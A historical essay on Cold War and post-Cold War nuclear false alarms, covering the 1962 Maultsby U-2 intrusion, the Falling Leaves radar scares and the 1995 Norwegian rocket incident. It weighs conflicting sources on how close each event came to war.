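Strategic Air Command had known for some time that Maultsby was over the Soviet Union. Soviet radar stations reported by radio to a nationwide network, and because everyone on the network needed the data at once, they could not use strong encryption. American listening posts picked up the signals. Officers in Nebraska therefore had the U-2 and the MiGs plotted on the same screen. (ArcticToday has a radar at Galena, in western Alaska, following the plane from nearly a thousand miles away, but the curve of the Earth hides even an aircraft at 70,000 feet from a ground radar beyond about 375 miles.)

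They did not pass this on to the pilot, because sending an exact position over an open radio would have revealed to Soviet listeners that the Americans were reading their air-defence traffic. Okimoto and his colleagues had to work out the plane's position from the stars and the sunrise. Maultsby remained angry about this for the rest of his life. The secrecy may well have lengthened the intrusion, though it is impossible to say by how many minutes.

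When the MiGs turned east behind him, headquarters asked the Alaskan Air Command to send up two F-102 fighters from Galena. Earlier that week, technicians had replaced the fighters' conventional missiles with nuclear ones, the standard procedure at a higher alert. The political scientist Scott Sagan reported the nuclear loading before Dobbs did, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and later accounts agree with both of them but differ on which alert level triggered it. ArcticToday gives DEFCON 3, while The National Interest's *A U-2 Spyplane Went Missing Over the North Pole* gives DEFCON 2. DEFCON 3 fits better, because only Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, and these fighters belonged to a different command.

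The F-102s carried the Falcon, a nuclear air-to-air missile for destroying formations of bombers. Only the president could authorise its use, but Dobbs found that a pilot could fire one by pressing a few buttons, and nobody could stop him because he was alone in the cockpit. One of the two pilots, Leon Schmutz, was 26 and not long out of flight school. He wondered what he would do if he met the MiGs, since a nuclear warhead was his only means of defence.

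Nothing suggests that the two groups of fighters met. If they had, a pilot under fire could have set off a nuclear explosion over or near the Bering Strait, even if Moscow had not misread the U-2's flight.

### When Washington heard

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, learned of the flight while he and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were discussing when to attack Cuba. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* records that he asked what "early and timely execution" of the attack plan would mean, and that General LeMay, by now the Air Force chief of staff, answered Sunday or Monday, the next two days. Shortly afterwards McNamara told the Chiefs that a U-2 was "lost off Alaska" and that he must inform the secretary of state at once. He left at 1.41 p.m. and returned five minutes later. He telephoned Kennedy at 1.45, and the Pentagon told the State Department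 at 1.47.

Maultsby had crossed the Soviet coast at 11.59, so the news took an hour and forty-two minutes to reach the defence secretary and four more minutes to reach the president. By then the U-2 had been gliding for a quarter of an hour and had left Soviet airspace, so neither man could have warned Moscow while the plane was still there, even with a fast way to reach it.

General David Burchinal, who was at the Pentagon, gave a more dramatic version in a 1975 interview. He remembered McNamara shouting that this meant war with the Soviet Union and that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow. The quotation can't be accurate as it stands, because, as the National Security Archive points out, the hotline did not exist until after the crisis. The notes of the meeting contain no such outburst, but they may understate McNamara's agitation, and the Chiefs later had the original tapes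 and transcripts destroyed.

The first reports were also partly wrong. At 2 p.m. the Pentagon told the White House that the plane had developed "gyro trouble" and that a radio direction finder had located it off Wrangel Island, north of Chukotka. The plane seemed to have "overflown, or come close to" Soviet territory, and both sides had fighters in the air. In his journals, Maultsby blamed the aurora, not a gyroscope. A direction finder may really have located the plane, or the Pentagon may have said so to avoid mentioning the intercepted radar traffic.

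Roger Hilsman, the State Department's chief of intelligence, ran upstairs to tell Kennedy about the fighters. He feared that the Soviet leadership would see the plane as the forerunner of a nuclear attack. Kennedy gave a short laugh and said, "There's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word." Three minutes after the Pentagon's 2 p.m. report, an officer told McNamara and the Chiefs that the U-2 over Cuba was also overdue, by 30 to 40 minutes.

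### The Soviet reading

The best-known evidence is Khrushchev's (1962) *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, in which he agreed to take the missiles out of Cuba. He complained that an American plane had flown over Chukotka on 28 October, local time, and asked whether it was a provocation. He warned that an intruding plane "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber", which might push the Soviet Union to "a fateful step". He added that this mistake was easier to make because the United States had long said it kept nuclear bombers constantly on patrol.

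Khrushchev asked what could happen, but did not write that anyone had mistaken the flight for a nuclear attack. He called the aircraft "one of your reconnaissance planes", so his staff had identified it at least that far by the time he wrote. He was also negotiating a retreat over Cuba, and the flight gave him something to hold against Kennedy. He reminded Kennedy of the U-2 that Soviet forces shot down in 1960 and of another that had crossed the border near Sakhalin in August 1962. Kennedy had blamed the weather for the Sakhalin flight and promised that it would not happen again. Khrushchev accepted that the weather had been bad, but argued that it could not have carried a plane over the border if the Pentagon had not been sending planes so close.

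Khrushchev's complaint was public from the start, because the Soviet news agency TASS broadcast the message in English, although Dobbs calls it private. Rubenstein notes in *U.S. Plane Wanders Over Soviet Territory, JFK “Regrets” Incident* that its language was much milder than that of earlier Soviet protests about U-2s. It does not read as if Khrushchev believed his officers had nearly started a war the night before, although he may have softened it to protect the agreement.

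No evidence has come to light that anyone on the Soviet warning staff treated the flight as an attack. Neither Dobbs nor the National Security Archive cites a Soviet officer who thought so, or a message telling Moscow that an attack had begun. They document radar operators tracking one intruder and fighters going up to shoot it down, which was the normal air-defence response to a spy plane. The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because the charts and memos come from American files. American listeners were following the air-defence network, which would not necessarily have carried what generals in Moscow were saying to the commanders of missiles and bombers.

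Nobody has identified the strange voice on the radio, but Dobbs presumes that it was a Soviet controller trying to lure the pilot inland. If he is right, the voice is a small clue that somebody on the Soviet side took Maultsby for a lost American worth capturing or bringing down, because a controller who believed that the plane carried a hydrogen bomb would hardly have drawn it further in.

### What one aircraft could prove

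The strength of a sighting as evidence of an attack depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sighting is if an attack is under way than if it is not. The ratio was low for Maultsby's plane and fell as the flight went on. Strategic Air Command had over 1,400 bombers ready, so in an attack radar operators would have expected to see many of them in several places, not one aircraft circling back over Chukotka. The U-2 flew some 10,000 feet above the MiGs' ceiling, higher than American bombers cruised. Maultsby was calling "Mayday" on the emergency channel and sending uncoded messages. After ninety minutes with no other aircraft and no explosions, the lone plane was if anything evidence against an attack.

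The U-2 was in a poor position to start a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union kept fighters at Pevek and Anadyr, but the region mattered mainly for tin and gold and as a winter refuge for ships. Moscow was about 3,500 miles away, a flight of seven or eight hours for a U-2. A Soviet officer who feared an attack could have tracked the plane for hours and lost very little by waiting.

Hilsman's fear is harder to dismiss because it did not depend on mistaking the aircraft for a bomber. The historian Serhii Plokhy, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dragon Lady Down* (2021), also describes the worry in Washington as one about "final preparations before a strike". Correctly identifying a reconnaissance plane would not have removed that worry, since a state about to attack may well want one last look. The darkness made a photographic mission less likely, but U-2s also carried equipment for recording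 radar and radio signals, as Burr notes of the missions near Cuba. An intruder that causes radars to switch on and fighters to take off reveals their locations to enemy planners. However, such flights had happened before without an attack following, and Khrushchev's own list of them shows that his government knew this.

Soviet leaders had good reason to expect an attack that day, at least on Cuba, so they would have needed less evidence to believe one had started. Officers were also acting without waiting for their leaders. The same day, a Soviet general in Cuba had the other U-2 shot down against Moscow's orders, and in Alaska a lieutenant had physical control of a nuclear missile. The MiGs failed to shoot Maultsby down because he was flying 10,000 feet above them. If they had succeeded, Kennedy would have faced the loss of two U-2s in one day, in a week when his military chiefs already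 wanted to strike.

The flight was dangerous, but the usual description does not fit it very well. ArcticToday's title says it nearly triggered war, and the Soviet evidence for that is Khrushchev's question and a routine interception. A nuclear explosion could more plausibly have come from a fight between the two groups of fighters.

### Two missile tests on 26 October

The day before Maultsby's flight, the United States launched two intercontinental missiles in scheduled tests, one from each coast. Sagan found both episodes in military records while writing *The Limits of Safety*.

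The first missile was an Atlas at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, a test range that became a combat base in a crisis. When the alert began, crews put nuclear warheads on nine missiles there and aimed them at the Soviet bloc. The Atlas, which was ready for a test the Air Force had arranged earlier, kept its dummy warhead. A crew launched it over the Pacific at 4 a.m. on 26 October. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's finding that political leaders in Washington gave no further order for the launch and did not know about it.

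The worry was that Soviet intelligence might have learned that missiles at Vandenberg were receiving warheads and then heard that one had been launched. It is unknown whether Soviet intelligence noticed either. Michael Krepon notes in the same article that Moscow had no warning satellite in 1962 and that its first missile-warning radars were eight years away. No Soviet sensor could have set off an immediate alarm, which makes the launch less dangerous than it would have been twenty years later. Soviet officials would have had to rely on agents, ships or newspapers. *How Vandenberg Became a ‘One-Stop Shop for Peace Activists’*, by Bowlus, says a Californian newspaper did report the launch the next day, from a terse announcement of "routine training".

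Some people have called the launch a deliberate provocation. Sagan disagreed, telling Bowlus, "This was mindlessness." His explanation is more likely, because the test was already scheduled, nobody ever claimed credit for it, and it would have been a weak signal without an explanation to the other side.

On the afternoon of the same day, a Titan II missile took off from Florida towards the South Atlantic, and this time it alarmed Americans. All the large missile-warning radars faced north, towards the Soviet Union. When Soviet missiles were discovered in Cuba, the Air Force hurriedly turned three other radars to the south in an operation called Falling Leaves. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) reproduces much of Sagan's account of it. The best of the three radars, at Moorestown in New Jersey, began watching Cuba on 24 October. A radar at Laredo in Texas was not ready until the 28th,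 and one at Thomasville in Alabama was out of action for over 16 per cent of the emergency.

Nobody had told the Moorestown operators about the Titan before it appeared on their screens. They expected at most five minutes' warning of a missile from Cuba. After a few tense minutes, the radar showed the Titan heading south-east, with no predicted impact in the United States, and they recognised it as American. They had to rely on its direction because the second radar, at Laredo, was not yet running.

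Kelly writes that the episode could have sparked a nuclear exchange. Sagan, in the passage that Kelly quotes, calls it a "relatively minor" scare.

The Pentagon postponed every missile test whose path crossed Cuba, including a Thor launch due on 24 October, because Soviet or Cuban forces might mistake a test for an attack or debris might fall on the island. Fragments of another Thor had landed there in November 1960 and reportedly killed a cow. No one seems to have considered that operators of the new American radars might also mistake a test for an attack.

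### The report of a missile heading for Tampa

Moorestown's more serious false alarm came on the morning of 28 October, within hours of the broadcast of Khrushchev's letter. Its operators reported that a missile was on its way from Cuba and would land near Tampa, Florida. Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses* explains that the site was running a test recording of an attack when a satellite rose above the horizon in the direction of Cuba. The operators mistook the simulated missile and the real object for a single attack.

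This alarm therefore had two sources, test data and a harmless satellite. The satellite should have been easy to rule out because its orbit was predictable, but in Sagan's account, the centre that normally told the radar operators about passing satellites had been given other work because of the crisis. The operators gave NORAD a time of impact, and the report was discredited only when that time passed and nothing exploded near Tampa.

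Commanders could wait because the predicted attack was a single missile and only minutes away. They risked little by checking whether Tampa had been hit. A report of hundreds of missiles heading for the bomber bases would have put far more pressure on them to act first.

Sagan counts at least three false warnings from Falling Leaves. The last came from Laredo, where operators of the newly operational radar mistook a satellite for missiles. The official report on the operation listed no serious false warnings and recommended setting up the same system in any future crisis. Sagan found the incidents in the command post's log books and confirmed them with unit histories and interviews.

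He was using the radars to test two theories about dangerous technology. According to the first, a careful organisation can make it safe, above all by adding back-ups. According to the second, accidents will happen in a complicated system whose parts affect one another quickly, however careful people are, and back-ups can add new ways to fail. Falling Leaves provided some evidence for each theory. Moorestown's crew correctly identified the Titan with a single radar, and their superiors fixed the cause within a day. But the radars, which were meant to make the country safer, produced alarms that could not have happened without them. Inadequately trained contractors staffed the control centre at Laredo, and classified messages between Thomasville and its headquarters took over two hours.

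Other incidents that week followed the same pattern. Raising the alert put nuclear missiles on the F-102s and warheads on the rockets beside the test Atlas, and it took staff away from tracking satellites. Routine tests and sampling flights continued as scheduled because no one was responsible for checking the schedule against the crisis. These incidents explain how a measure meant to reduce surprise can make surprises more likely, but they cannot show how often alerts go wrong, because the sample is small and Sagan chose the operation expecting it to distinguish between the theories.

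### Remedies

That same afternoon, McNamara learned that a second U-2 had taken off for the North Pole along Maultsby's route, and he ordered it back. He then cancelled U-2 air-sampling flights worldwide and demanded a full investigation. Dobbs and the National Security Archive report that the administration soon grounded all U-2s temporarily. The Air Force barred Maultsby from flying north of southern Alaska.

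Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, explained on 28 October that the plane had carried neither weapons nor cameras and had been sampling the air after Soviet nuclear tests. He called the intrusion a "serious navigational error", expressed regret and promised every precaution against another. The explanation was essentially true but inaccurate about the return flight. He wrote that the pilot had immediately called for help and flown back to his home base by the most direct route, but Maultsby had wandered for an hour and a half and landed at Kotzebue. Kennedy had given Khrushchev a similar promise after the Sakhalin flight less than two months earlier, but evidently no one had reviewed the flights to the Pole as a result.

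The Air Force had still not published its investigation when Dobbs wrote in 2008. Burr notes that Strategic Air Command's history of its operations in the crisis omits the flight. The official history of Maultsby's unit calls his mission "100 percent successful".

The Titan scare led to the quickest fix. Colonel William Watts, from the division responsible for the radars, flew to Florida to arrange for launch crews to notify the radar sites before launches, and the test centre had changed its procedure by 27 October. Sagan found no further alarms from American test missiles during the crisis. Nobody investigated the Atlas launch at Vandenberg, and nothing changed there. Officials later delayed missile tests at Vandenberg in 2013, because of tension with North Korea, and in 2022, because of tension with Russia, so that neither country would mistake a test for an attack.

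## The Norwegian research rocket of 1995

Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket on 25 January 1995 from Andøya, an island off northern Norway. Norway had told Russia about the launch more than a month earlier, whereas in the Titan scare of 1962 nobody had told the American radar operators that their own side was about to launch a missile. The Norwegian launch still surprised the Russian radar operators. Russian early-warning radars detected the rocket and raised an alarm, and the next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his Cheget for the first time. One former CIA official has called this the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but Podvig doubts that the alarm even reached Yeltsin.

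### The notice of 21 December 1994

The Norwegian foreign ministry announced the launch in a letter to the foreign embassies in Oslo. Podvig's website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, has published the full text. Three rockets would launch from Andøya between 15 January and 10 February, one a four-stage Black Brant XII and the other two small meteorological rockets. Each could launch on any day in that period, depending on scientific conditions, between 5 a.m. and noon local time. Most of the rest of the letter lists coordinates for the areas where rocket parts would fall, so that "seagoing traffic" could take care. The ministry asked the ambassadors to pass the information to their national authorities and said no reply was necessary.

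A Russian officer who read the letter would have known the launch site and the 27-day period in which the launch would take place, but not the exact day. The ministry did not mention the rocket's size, peak height or speed. The officer could have worked out some of this from the landing coordinates. The last stage of the Black Brant was due to come down about 1,800 km north of Andøya, well beyond the Svalbard archipelago, while the meteorological rockets would land less than 100 km away. Anyone who plotted both points on a map would have noticed that one of the three rockets was far more powerful than the others. The only words in the letter that drew attention to this difference were "four stage".

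Accounts differ on why the warning failed. In *NATO Expansion*, a speech to the US Senate, Senator Pat Roberts (1998) said that the letter "got lost in the mail". He was introducing an article by David Hoffman of the *Washington Post*, which is still the fullest account of the alarm. Hoffman wrote that the letter disappeared inside the Russian bureaucracy and never reached the radar crews, although earlier notices had. Roberts's version is hard to believe, because a Russian government spokesman, Valery Grishin, said on the day of the launch that Norway had supplied details of the rocket in advance, as The Independent reported.

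The second explanation came from an unnamed Russian general, who told the press that foreign ministry officials had taken the letter too literally and warned ships, as requested, but not the armed forces. This is believable because seagoing traffic is the only audience named in the letter.

Podvig suggested the third when he published the letter. The Russians may have registered it properly without anyone noticing that this rocket would be much bigger than the 600 or so that Norway had launched from Andøya before, in which case the operators would have expected another small one. Twenty years later, in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) preferred a simpler account, in which the radar operators, and perhaps the command centre above them, never received the notice.

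General Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the radar forces, said soon after the launch, "We were not informed." That counts against the third explanation, though a commander whose staff had overlooked a letter would have had reason to say the same. Nobody has published Russian records that trace the letter from the embassy onwards, so the exact point of failure is unknown. The launch notices that Moscow and Washington agreed in 1988 to exchange covered only ballistic missiles, not research rockets. Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident.

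### The flight

The rocket left Andøya at about 7.24 a.m. Norwegian time (9.24 in Moscow). According to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*, scientists wanted to know what drives a fountain of electrically charged gas that shoots thousands of miles into space from the sunlit side of the upper atmosphere. The instruments flew north over Svalbard and reached nearly 1,500 km, several times the height at which space stations orbit.

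Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, by Hoffman's count, and this one was bigger than any of them. Its builders used surplus American rocket engines, and the first stage came from a retired American battlefield missile, according to Chatham House. The fourth and last stage burned out 93 seconds after launch, and the rocket coasted from then on.

Podvig identifies the radar that detected the rocket as the one near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula in Russia's far north-west. Other radars probably detected it too. The Moscow Times' *False Report Of Missile Attack Sets Off Alarm* cites a statement by Interfax, a Russian news agency, that three Russian warning systems had picked up the launch.

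The peak height is enough to work out how fast the rocket was climbing when its engines stopped. Let h be the peak height, about 1,450 km, R the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and g the strength of gravity at the ground, 9.81 m/s². The upward speed is then

v = √(2gh × R/(R + h)) ≈ 4.8 km/s.

The fraction R/(R + h) accounts for gravity weakening with height. A body coasting upwards at this speed takes nearly eleven minutes to stop and as long again to fall, so the whole flight lasted a little over twenty minutes. To land 1,800 km away in that time, the rocket also had to move north at a little under 2 km/s, less than half its climbing speed.

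A rocket's landing point depends mainly on its horizontal velocity. On this flight, an error of 100 metres per second in measuring that velocity would have shifted the predicted landing point by about 100 km. While the engines were still burning, even a perfect measurement would not have been enough to predict the landing point, because the Russians did not know when the last engine would stop. The Olenegorsk radar was about 700 km east of Andøya, so the curve of the Earth hid the rocket until it had climbed to about 40 km. The operators can only have seen the later part of its powered flight.

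The rocket could certainly have reached Moscow. Sokolov said that it could have flown 3,500 km on the best path. That is about right for its speed, but he was mistaken in calling it the distance to Moscow, which is only about 1,850 km from Andøya. The predicted landing point in the Arctic was almost exactly as far away, so the same flight turned to the south-east would have ended close to the city.

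For about the first two minutes, the rocket could have been heading for the Arctic Ocean, the Kola Peninsula or Moscow. The doubt should have shrunk quickly once the engines stopped. One minute later, rockets bound for Moscow and the Arctic would have been about 200 km apart, and a radar built to track missiles ought to distinguish them.

The steep climb also gave the Russians time, because a rocket coasting upwards at 4.8 km/s cannot come down in less than twenty minutes. Hoffman writes that the missile could have hit the Kola Peninsula, where Russia bases nuclear-armed submarines, in five or six minutes. That would be true of one on an ordinary, lower path. Once the operators had measured the climb, they could have ruled out an early impact on the submarine bases, unless they thought the rocket had another stage to fire.

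### Why it looked like an attack

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, compared the rocket to a multi-stage missile launched from a submarine, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said it might have looked to the operators like one from a Trident submarine. The rocket also rose from a region that Soviet planners had considered a likely corridor for an attack. An American submarine had collided with a Russian one in the Arctic in 1993, as Chatham House notes, so the officers had recent evidence of American submarines nearby.

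Russia has not released any radar data, so outsiders cannot check how close the resemblance was. Sokolov claimed only that civilian and nuclear missiles "look practically the same" early in flight. His account also complicates the story that the rocket was mistaken for a submarine's missile, because he said the duty officer had reported a ballistic missile launched from Norwegian territory. If so, the officer had the launch site roughly right, and anyone who suspected a Trident had to assume that he had misplaced the launch by some distance. That assumption would not have been absurd, since Andøya is on the coast and the radar could not see the first part of the flight.

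A single missile would be an odd way to start a nuclear war unless it was meant to blind the other side. Just before the main attack, an attacker might set off a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, which can disrupt radars and damage electronics over a huge area. The rocket's path fit this kind of attack better than an attack on a city. A missile flying from Andøya to Moscow on the path that takes the least energy would peak at a little over 400 km, and this rocket was climbing to more than three times that height.

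It would also have left much less time, because a warhead could have exploded a few hundred kilometres up within about three minutes of launch. Showing that the rocket would land in the sea would not have ruled out such an explosion.

There is no record from the day that anyone thought this kind of attack was happening, though Russian planners had quite likely studied it. Hoffman attributes the fear to Western officials, who said later that it "might have been" a factor. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) has collected Western and Russian accounts, and several Russian ones from 2014 onwards mention a blinding explosion. One of these, in the armed forces' newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*, concerns a radar station at Pechora, in northern Russia. An earlier account contradicts them. In 1997 an officer at an early-warning station told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the rocket was heading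 for Spitsbergen, the main island of Svalbard, and that "the situation required no extraordinary actions on our part".

### How far the alarm went

The main claims about the incident rest on evidence of very different quality:

| Claim | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Norway notified Russia in advance | Documented | The letter survives, and a Russian spokesman confirmed it on the day |
| Russian radars detected the rocket and officers reported it | Documented | The commander of the radar forces described the report |
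| Officers feared a blinding nuclear explosion | Disputed | Later accounts mention it, but an officer from a warning station saw no danger |
| Yeltsin used the Cheget during the flight | Disputed | He said so the next day, but some evidence points to a later demonstration |
| Russian nuclear forces went on alert | Disputed | Accounts range from a general alert to one that never reached the missile crews |
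| Generals told Yeltsin to launch, or he broke the rules by waiting | Unsupported | No witness or document |

The first public version of the story, which Interfax reported later on the day of the launch, falsely claimed that Russian forces had shot down an incoming combat missile. The news briefly jolted the currency markets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995). Podvig points out that Russia had no missile defences in the region, so the report should have aroused suspicion at once. Norway explained the launch within an hour, and Interfax withdrew the story, blaming a high-ranking military source. On Andøya, calls from the mainland and abroad jammed the islanders' telephone lines.

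By that evening the affair seemed to be over, and Russia's new ambassador in Oslo, Yury Fokin, said that it "was nothing but a misunderstanding". The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line To Track Path Of Missile* reports that Yeltsin's later remarks puzzled diplomats because they contradicted the ambassador's.

The *Financial Times* of 27 January quoted Yeltsin as saying, "I indeed yesterday used for the first time my 'black' suitcase with the button". He added that he had immediately contacted the defence minister and the generals he needed, and that "we tracked the path of this rocket from beginning to end".

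Taken literally, some of this is wrong. The Cheget has no button that launches missiles. It passes on the president's permission, and the General Staff sends the launch order. Yeltsin also can't have followed the rocket from the beginning, because the radar could not detect it taking off. But a politician could easily make these errors when speaking loosely about a real event, so they don't settle whether it happened.

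### The case for Yeltsin's version

The most detailed support comes from Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of the Cheget, who told Hoffman how the alarm had spread. He said the radar operators were under great pressure. Nobody wanted to miss another intruder after Mathias Rust, a young German, flew a light aircraft through the Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square in 1987, but the operators' superiors could also reprimand them for a panicky false alarm. They compromised by reporting an unidentified missile with an unknown destination.

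A general on duty then faced the same choice and decided it was better to pass on the alert than to take the blame for a disaster. The alert went from his terminal into Kavkaz, the secure network that connects the leadership, and set off signals on the three briefcases held by Yeltsin, defence minister Pavel Grachev and chief of the General Staff Mikhail Kolesnikov. The three men talked by telephone and watched the rocket's progress on their terminals.

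Two other Russian experts say that the briefcase came into use. Alexander Pikayev, who surveyed Russia's early-warning system in 1997, told Frontline in *Alexander Pikayev* that the system had proved its efficiency and that Yeltsin had been able to use his briefcase for the first time. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the computers had classified the rocket as a combat missile and that the system had activated automatically, all the way up to Yeltsin's briefcase. The alert level returned to normal within minutes.

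Devyanin writes that officers at two levels chose to pass on the alert, while Sokov writes that the machinery did it alone. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book that Podvig edited in 2001, makes Devyanin's version more likely. It explains that a warning could go to the top without an officer's confirmation if the signs of an attack exceeded a certain number. One rocket would be unlikely to produce that many signs.

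Devyanin knew how the equipment worked, but Hoffman does not say whether Devyanin was on duty that morning, heard about the events from colleagues or worked out what the system would have done.

### The case against it

Podvig has become more sceptical over the years about how far the alarm went. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2004), he wrote that it seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. Two months later, *Dealerting reconsidered* (2005), on his Russian Nuclear Forces Project website, called this disputed and said that the story had acquired its own mythology. In 2020 he told Russia Matters that the alarm was "highly unlikely" to have reached Yeltsin and had probably got only as far as the command centre of the early-warning army. In 2025 he wrote that the information apparently did reach some command centre in Moscow, but that the circumstances strongly suggested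 that Yeltsin had not used the Cheget that day.

Podvig gives two reasons. No well-informed source without a stake in the story has confirmed that the terminals came on, and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the following day. His evidence for the demonstration is a message that Bruce Blair sent him in January 2014. Blair is an unexpected source, because he had been one of the main experts behind the alarming version. Blair told Hoffman in 1998 that the strategic forces had received a signal to increase their readiness, and that Yeltsin's deliberations had been confused when he would have had to decide on a launch.

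The message isn't public, and Podvig does not explain how Blair knew. The timing is also tight, because Yeltsin said on 26 January that he had used the briefcase "yesterday". If the demonstration took place on the 26th, it must have happened shortly before he spoke, and he must have dated it a day early. He might have done that to improve the story, but the published evidence doesn't show whether he did. The staged version is plausible and has better-informed support than one would expect, but it is not proven.

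### Did the nuclear forces go on alert?

Hoffman writes that the rocket caused a heightened level of alert throughout the Russian strategic forces, and cites testimony to the US Congress among his sources. The testimony he quotes describes a much milder reaction. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, said in 1996 that the Russian alert fell short of a full one and amounted at least to greater "strategic inquisitiveness". Woolsey had left the agency about two weeks before the launch.

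According to Sokov, the alert reportedly did not reach the launch teams at the missile bases. This may be compatible with the signal to increase readiness that Blair describes, if that signal went only to higher command posts. It does not fit the Nuclear Museum's website, which says that Russian nuclear forces went on high alert. A history page by EUCOM, the American military command in Europe, also says that they went on alert.

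Other retellings add that Yeltsin nearly decided to launch a nuclear strike. In 2013 Joseph Cirincione, an American writer on nuclear policy, wrote that "we believe" senior officers advised Yeltsin that he had to launch. He did not say who "we" were or why they believed it. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, cites reports that Yeltsin was poised to authorise a strike. NTI's *Russian President alerted of a nuclear missile heading toward Russian soil*, a short notice by a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, dates the rocket's launch to June and says Yeltsin "defied protocol" by not believing in the attack. Yeltsin did not defy the protocol that Podvig describes, which would not have obliged him to launch anything.

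Accounts also differ on how long the crisis lasted. In most, the Russians resolved it within minutes, but in 2020 the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* reported that it lasted around half an hour, which is longer than the rocket was in the air.

### Reasons to tell the story

Yeltsin had a motive to publicise an alarm. Russian forces had gone into Chechnya in December 1994 and were fighting badly. The day after his announcement, Veronika Kutsilo wrote in the newspaper *Kommersant* that the war had undermined Russia's image as a military superpower and that the Norwegian rocket "came in quite handy". It let the president remind the world of a nuclear briefcase that people had half forgotten. Andrew Higgins (1995), in *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, was also sceptical, though he thought the affair was more than a comedy of errors and pointed to "the worrying state of some minds in Moscow".

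The warning forces had their own reason to want an alarm. *Izvestia*'s sources said in 1997 that there had been a proposal to put the warning forces under the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces. An alarm was a chance to show Yeltsin how useful they were and to delay the change, which went ahead between 1997 and 1999. In 2014 *Krasnaya Zvezda* wrote that the episode had restored trust in the armed forces.

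American writers had different reasons to take the story seriously. Many worried about the decay of Russian forces. In a paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, Blair wrote that the risk of a mistaken Russian launch had been growing since the end of the Cold War. The timing was also embarrassing for Washington. Waller (1997), in *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative*, notes that the night before the launch, President Clinton had told Congress that no Russian missile was pointed at the children of America. Roberts used the episode in a debate about enlarging NATO.

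These motives explain why the story grew, but they are not evidence that it was false. A politician can use a real event, and Russian officials who played it down also had reputations to protect. General Vladimir Dvorkin, who ran a research institute of the defence ministry, said he saw no danger in the alarm, "none at all". He thought even an irrational leader would not launch because of one missile.

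### What the Russian system does with a single missile

Pry calls this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", claiming that a leader opened his briefcase in earnest, perceived a real threat, and could have decided at once to launch. There is conflicting evidence about whether Yeltsin opened the briefcase in earnest. Whether he perceived a real threat is uncertain even if Devyanin is right, since Devyanin describes a report of an unidentified missile, not of an attack. Podvig's strongest objection is to the claim that Yeltsin could have decided at once to launch, and it holds whether or not the alarm reached him.

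In peacetime, the Russian launch system cannot physically carry out a launch order. The leaders must first issue what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which connects the links between the General Staff and the missiles. If a warning reaches the General Staff and its officers consider it valid, they set up a conference call with the three leaders who hold Cheget briefcases. If the three agree, they send the preliminary command from their briefcases. Podvig thinks they would not need overwhelming evidence to send it, because the command doesn't launch anything.

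The General Staff then waits for proof of the attack, which normally means detecting nuclear explosions on Russian territory. The leaders would consider a launch order only after that, and they could still decide against one. No account of 25 January, not even the most dramatic, describes Yeltsin or anyone else issuing the preliminary command.

The system also distinguishes between a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch. Citing a 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov about the history of the Soviet forces, Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against one missile or even one nuclear explosion, because they would have presumed it was an accident. In 2020 he told Russia Matters more firmly that the system "is not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile launch". He rated the incident's danger "3 out of 10", without defining the scale,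 and said there had been far more serious incidents during the Cold War.

Waiting made sense because one missile could not have destroyed Russia's ability to strike back. Soviet planners expected to lose most of their land-based missiles in a full attack but still be able to retaliate with the rest. According to one Soviet document, about 15 per cent of the mobile launchers would survive, and these could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

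An earlier false alarm supports Podvig's account. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran its computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He had not told his superiors, and the data simulated a missile attack from China. The alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Nobody began the procedure for a retaliatory launch, even though this alarm showed an attack, while the one in 1995 showed only a single object of unknown purpose.

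Podvig's account is still uncertain because the Russian government has published almost nothing about these procedures, so he relies on interviews and the writings of former insiders. The chapter in his 2001 reference book also describes the procedures differently. In that chapter, launch on warning is the main Soviet option, and a "missile attack" signal from the early-warning system makes it technically possible to give the launch order, with no mention of waiting for explosions. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has openly listed reliable data on an incoming missile attack as a ground for using nuclear weapons. Podvig thinks this may be an attempt to keep attackers uncertain, and that the basic procedures have not changed. He may be right, but practice in the 1990s is not a reliable guide to practice now.

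Even under the procedures in the older chapter, the rocket would have been a weak basis for a launch. Russian satellites in 1995 watched the American missile fields but not the seas off Norway, so two-sensor confirmation was not possible. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the criteria were stricter when only radar was available, and the radars had to track the target for longer. The longer they tracked this rocket, the clearer it became that it was flying away from Russia. The satellites also gave no sign of a launch from American soil, and in the Nuclear Museum's view, Yeltsin could most likely tell from his terminal that no full-scale attack was under way.

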